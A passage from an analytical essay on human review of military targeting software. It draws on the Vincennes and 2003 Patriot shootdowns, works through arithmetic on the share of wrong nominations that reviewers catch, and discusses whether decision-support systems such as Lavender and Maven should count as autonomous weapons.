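*Authority to refuse* has to exist in practice as well as in the rules. If an officer can approve with one click but must write a page to refuse, tired officers will tend to approve. Communications can also fail. An Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard, after the operator tried to reach superiors for authorisation and could not get through. Bode and Watts report that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

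*Refusals that occur* are the easiest of the four to count. If officers have approved every one of 5,000 proposals, the count alone can't show whether the software is extremely accurate or the review does nothing.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Air defence crews have faced similar decisions for decades, and investigators have examined several of their worst mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship fired about four minutes after the airliner appeared on its radar, while its captain was already fighting Iranian gunboats. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship whose captain had held fire, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot.

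The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They told the captain it was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. Bode and Watts trace this mistake partly to the display. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number went to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who used the old number may have been reading the descent of the wrong aircraft. A senior officer could have caught the error by checking the screen but did not.

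Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, so nobody on the Vincennes was approving a machine's recommendation. Some analysts treat it as a case of too little trust in the machine. The case is therefore weak evidence for automation bias, but good evidence of how limited time and information affect a decision to fire. The USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, received the same radar data through a link. Its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Specialists on the Sides identified the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the Vincennes fired. A few more minutes, or a message from the Sides, might have prevented the attack.

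The Patriot accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are closer to the case of a person approving a target proposed by software. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 24 March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18 per cent, a rate the US Army called unacceptable. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate, but how the first accident happened is informative.

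Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew queried the aircraft's identification system, got no response, and fired. The British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. The officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. According to the British Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. The US Army already knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft but had not told its operators.

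This crew had the authority to refuse the target but little reason to do so. Their only check independent of the software's classification, the identification query, was unreliable and seemed to confirm the mistake. An extra minute would have helped only if they had used it to ask someone who knew where the British aircraft were.

The Army later required Patriot crews to get specific permission from an air force authority before firing, which added an independent check but took time. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, said the rule took the system "out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly. A headquarters that approves strikes on buildings usually has time for an independent check.

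Bode and Watts chose these cases because they were failures, so the cases show how a review can go wrong but not how often reviewers catch errors. An experiment could measure that rate by giving many officers the same nominations, some known to be wrong, and varying how much time and information each officer had.

### Of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong

Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong, the error rate that Abraham's sources reported for Lavender. If reviewers catch a share *r* of the errors, they reject 100*r* wrong nominations and approve the other 100(1 − *r*). The table assumes that they never reject a correct nomination.

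| *r* | Errors caught | Errors approved | Errors per 100 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 0.6 |

A human approved every target in every row of the table, but at *r* = 0 the results are the same as if the software had sent its list straight to the aircraft.

The information reviewers have and the checks they make limit *r*, the share of errors they catch. If 40 of the 100 wrong nominations come from an outdated database and reviewers have only that database, they can't catch any of the 40, so *r* can't exceed 0.6. If they check only that each target is a man, and five of the 100 wrong nominations are women, *r* can't exceed 0.05.

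Several reviewers can do much better than one, but only if they work independently. Suppose each of the three people in the IDF's procedure catches half of the errors that reach them. Of 100 errors, 50 pass the analyst, 25 pass the intelligence officer and about 12 pass the commander, so *r* is about 0.87 for the whole procedure. If the second and third reviewers only read the first one's summary, they may miss the same errors, and *r* would stay near 0.5.

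A larger volume of nominations can also cancel the benefit of review. If 10 per cent of the software's nominations are wrong, 1,000 nominations with no review will result in 100 wrong targets. With 10,000 nominations, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors will still approve 200 wrong targets.

A count of refusals gives an upper limit on *r* if someone has measured the software's error rate separately. If reviewers refused 20 of the 1,000 nominations, they caught at most 20 of the 100 errors, so *r* is at most 0.2. A high count is much less informative, because reviewers may also refuse correct nominations. One team might refuse 100 nominations, 80 of them wrong, for an *r* of 0.8. Another might refuse 100 at random and catch only about ten errors, for an *r* of about 0.1.

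Two tests would reveal more. Independent analysts could re-examine random samples of approved and refused nominations, using newer or fuller intelligence. Or an army could plant false nominations among the genuine ones, with a safeguard to stop any strike on them. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *r* would be 0.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.89. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real errors, and the reviewers must not know which nominations were planted. Damage reports after real strikes are a poorer source, because a destroyed building may hold no evidence of who was inside.

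Such tests would also help settle whether the software reduces harm overall. The IDF says that its tools make errors less likely, and human analysts do make mistakes without software. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reports that harm increased. Maven may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed, but the finding is a reason not to assume that faster analysis protects civilians.

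### Whether the software belongs in the definition

Sari treats decision-support systems as separate from autonomous weapons and outside the law on weapons, because these systems apply no force and a human always makes at least one decision between their output and an attack. The chair of the United Nations expert group similarly wrote in a 2021 paper that a weapon with autonomy only in functions other than selecting and engaging targets is not an autonomous weapon. Sari notes that Mustafa Can Sati takes a different view in a 2026 doctoral thesis.

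There are good practical reasons for the separation. A definition that included anything that helps someone choose a target might cover a radar display, a map or a database of telephone numbers. Maven also does work unrelated to attacks, and its makers can change it much more often than they could change a missile, so a review designed for missiles would be hard to apply to it. The officer who approves a target still has a legal duty to verify it and to weigh the harm to civilians, even if the software is outside the definition.

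Critics can answer that this leaves the most important step outside the rules on autonomy. A drone might pick one vehicle out of 400, or a program at headquarters might pick the same vehicle and an officer approve it in five seconds. If the officer never refuses, both arrangements would lead to the same attacks and the same mistakes, but the definition covers only the first. A government could therefore take a weapon out of the category by adding an approval button, even if the same people would be killed.

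Sari recognises part of this problem when he says automation can reduce an operator's choice to "confirmation". But his claim that a human decision separates the software from the attack holds only if confirmation counts as a decision. Whether it does depends on what happens in each headquarters, not on the definition of a decision-support system. Horowitz's position is easier to defend, because he wants separate terms for the two without treating the software as safer.

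Negotiators could narrow the exclusion for chosen targets instead of adding software to the definition. They could specify that personnel have determined a target only if they had information from outside the software, time to examine it and authority to refuse. A drone with a meaningless approval button would then still count as an autonomous weapon. But its status would again depend on how each unit used it, which a foreign inspector could hardly check.

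A separate rule on the use of decision-support software would be easier to apply. It could require armed forces to record what each reviewer saw, how long the review took and whether the reviewer rejected the target, and to test reviewers regularly with planted errors. The rule would apply whether the approved target went to a drone, a guided bomb or a pilot. It would also cover the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab, which no definition based on selecting and engaging targets would treat as an autonomous weapon.
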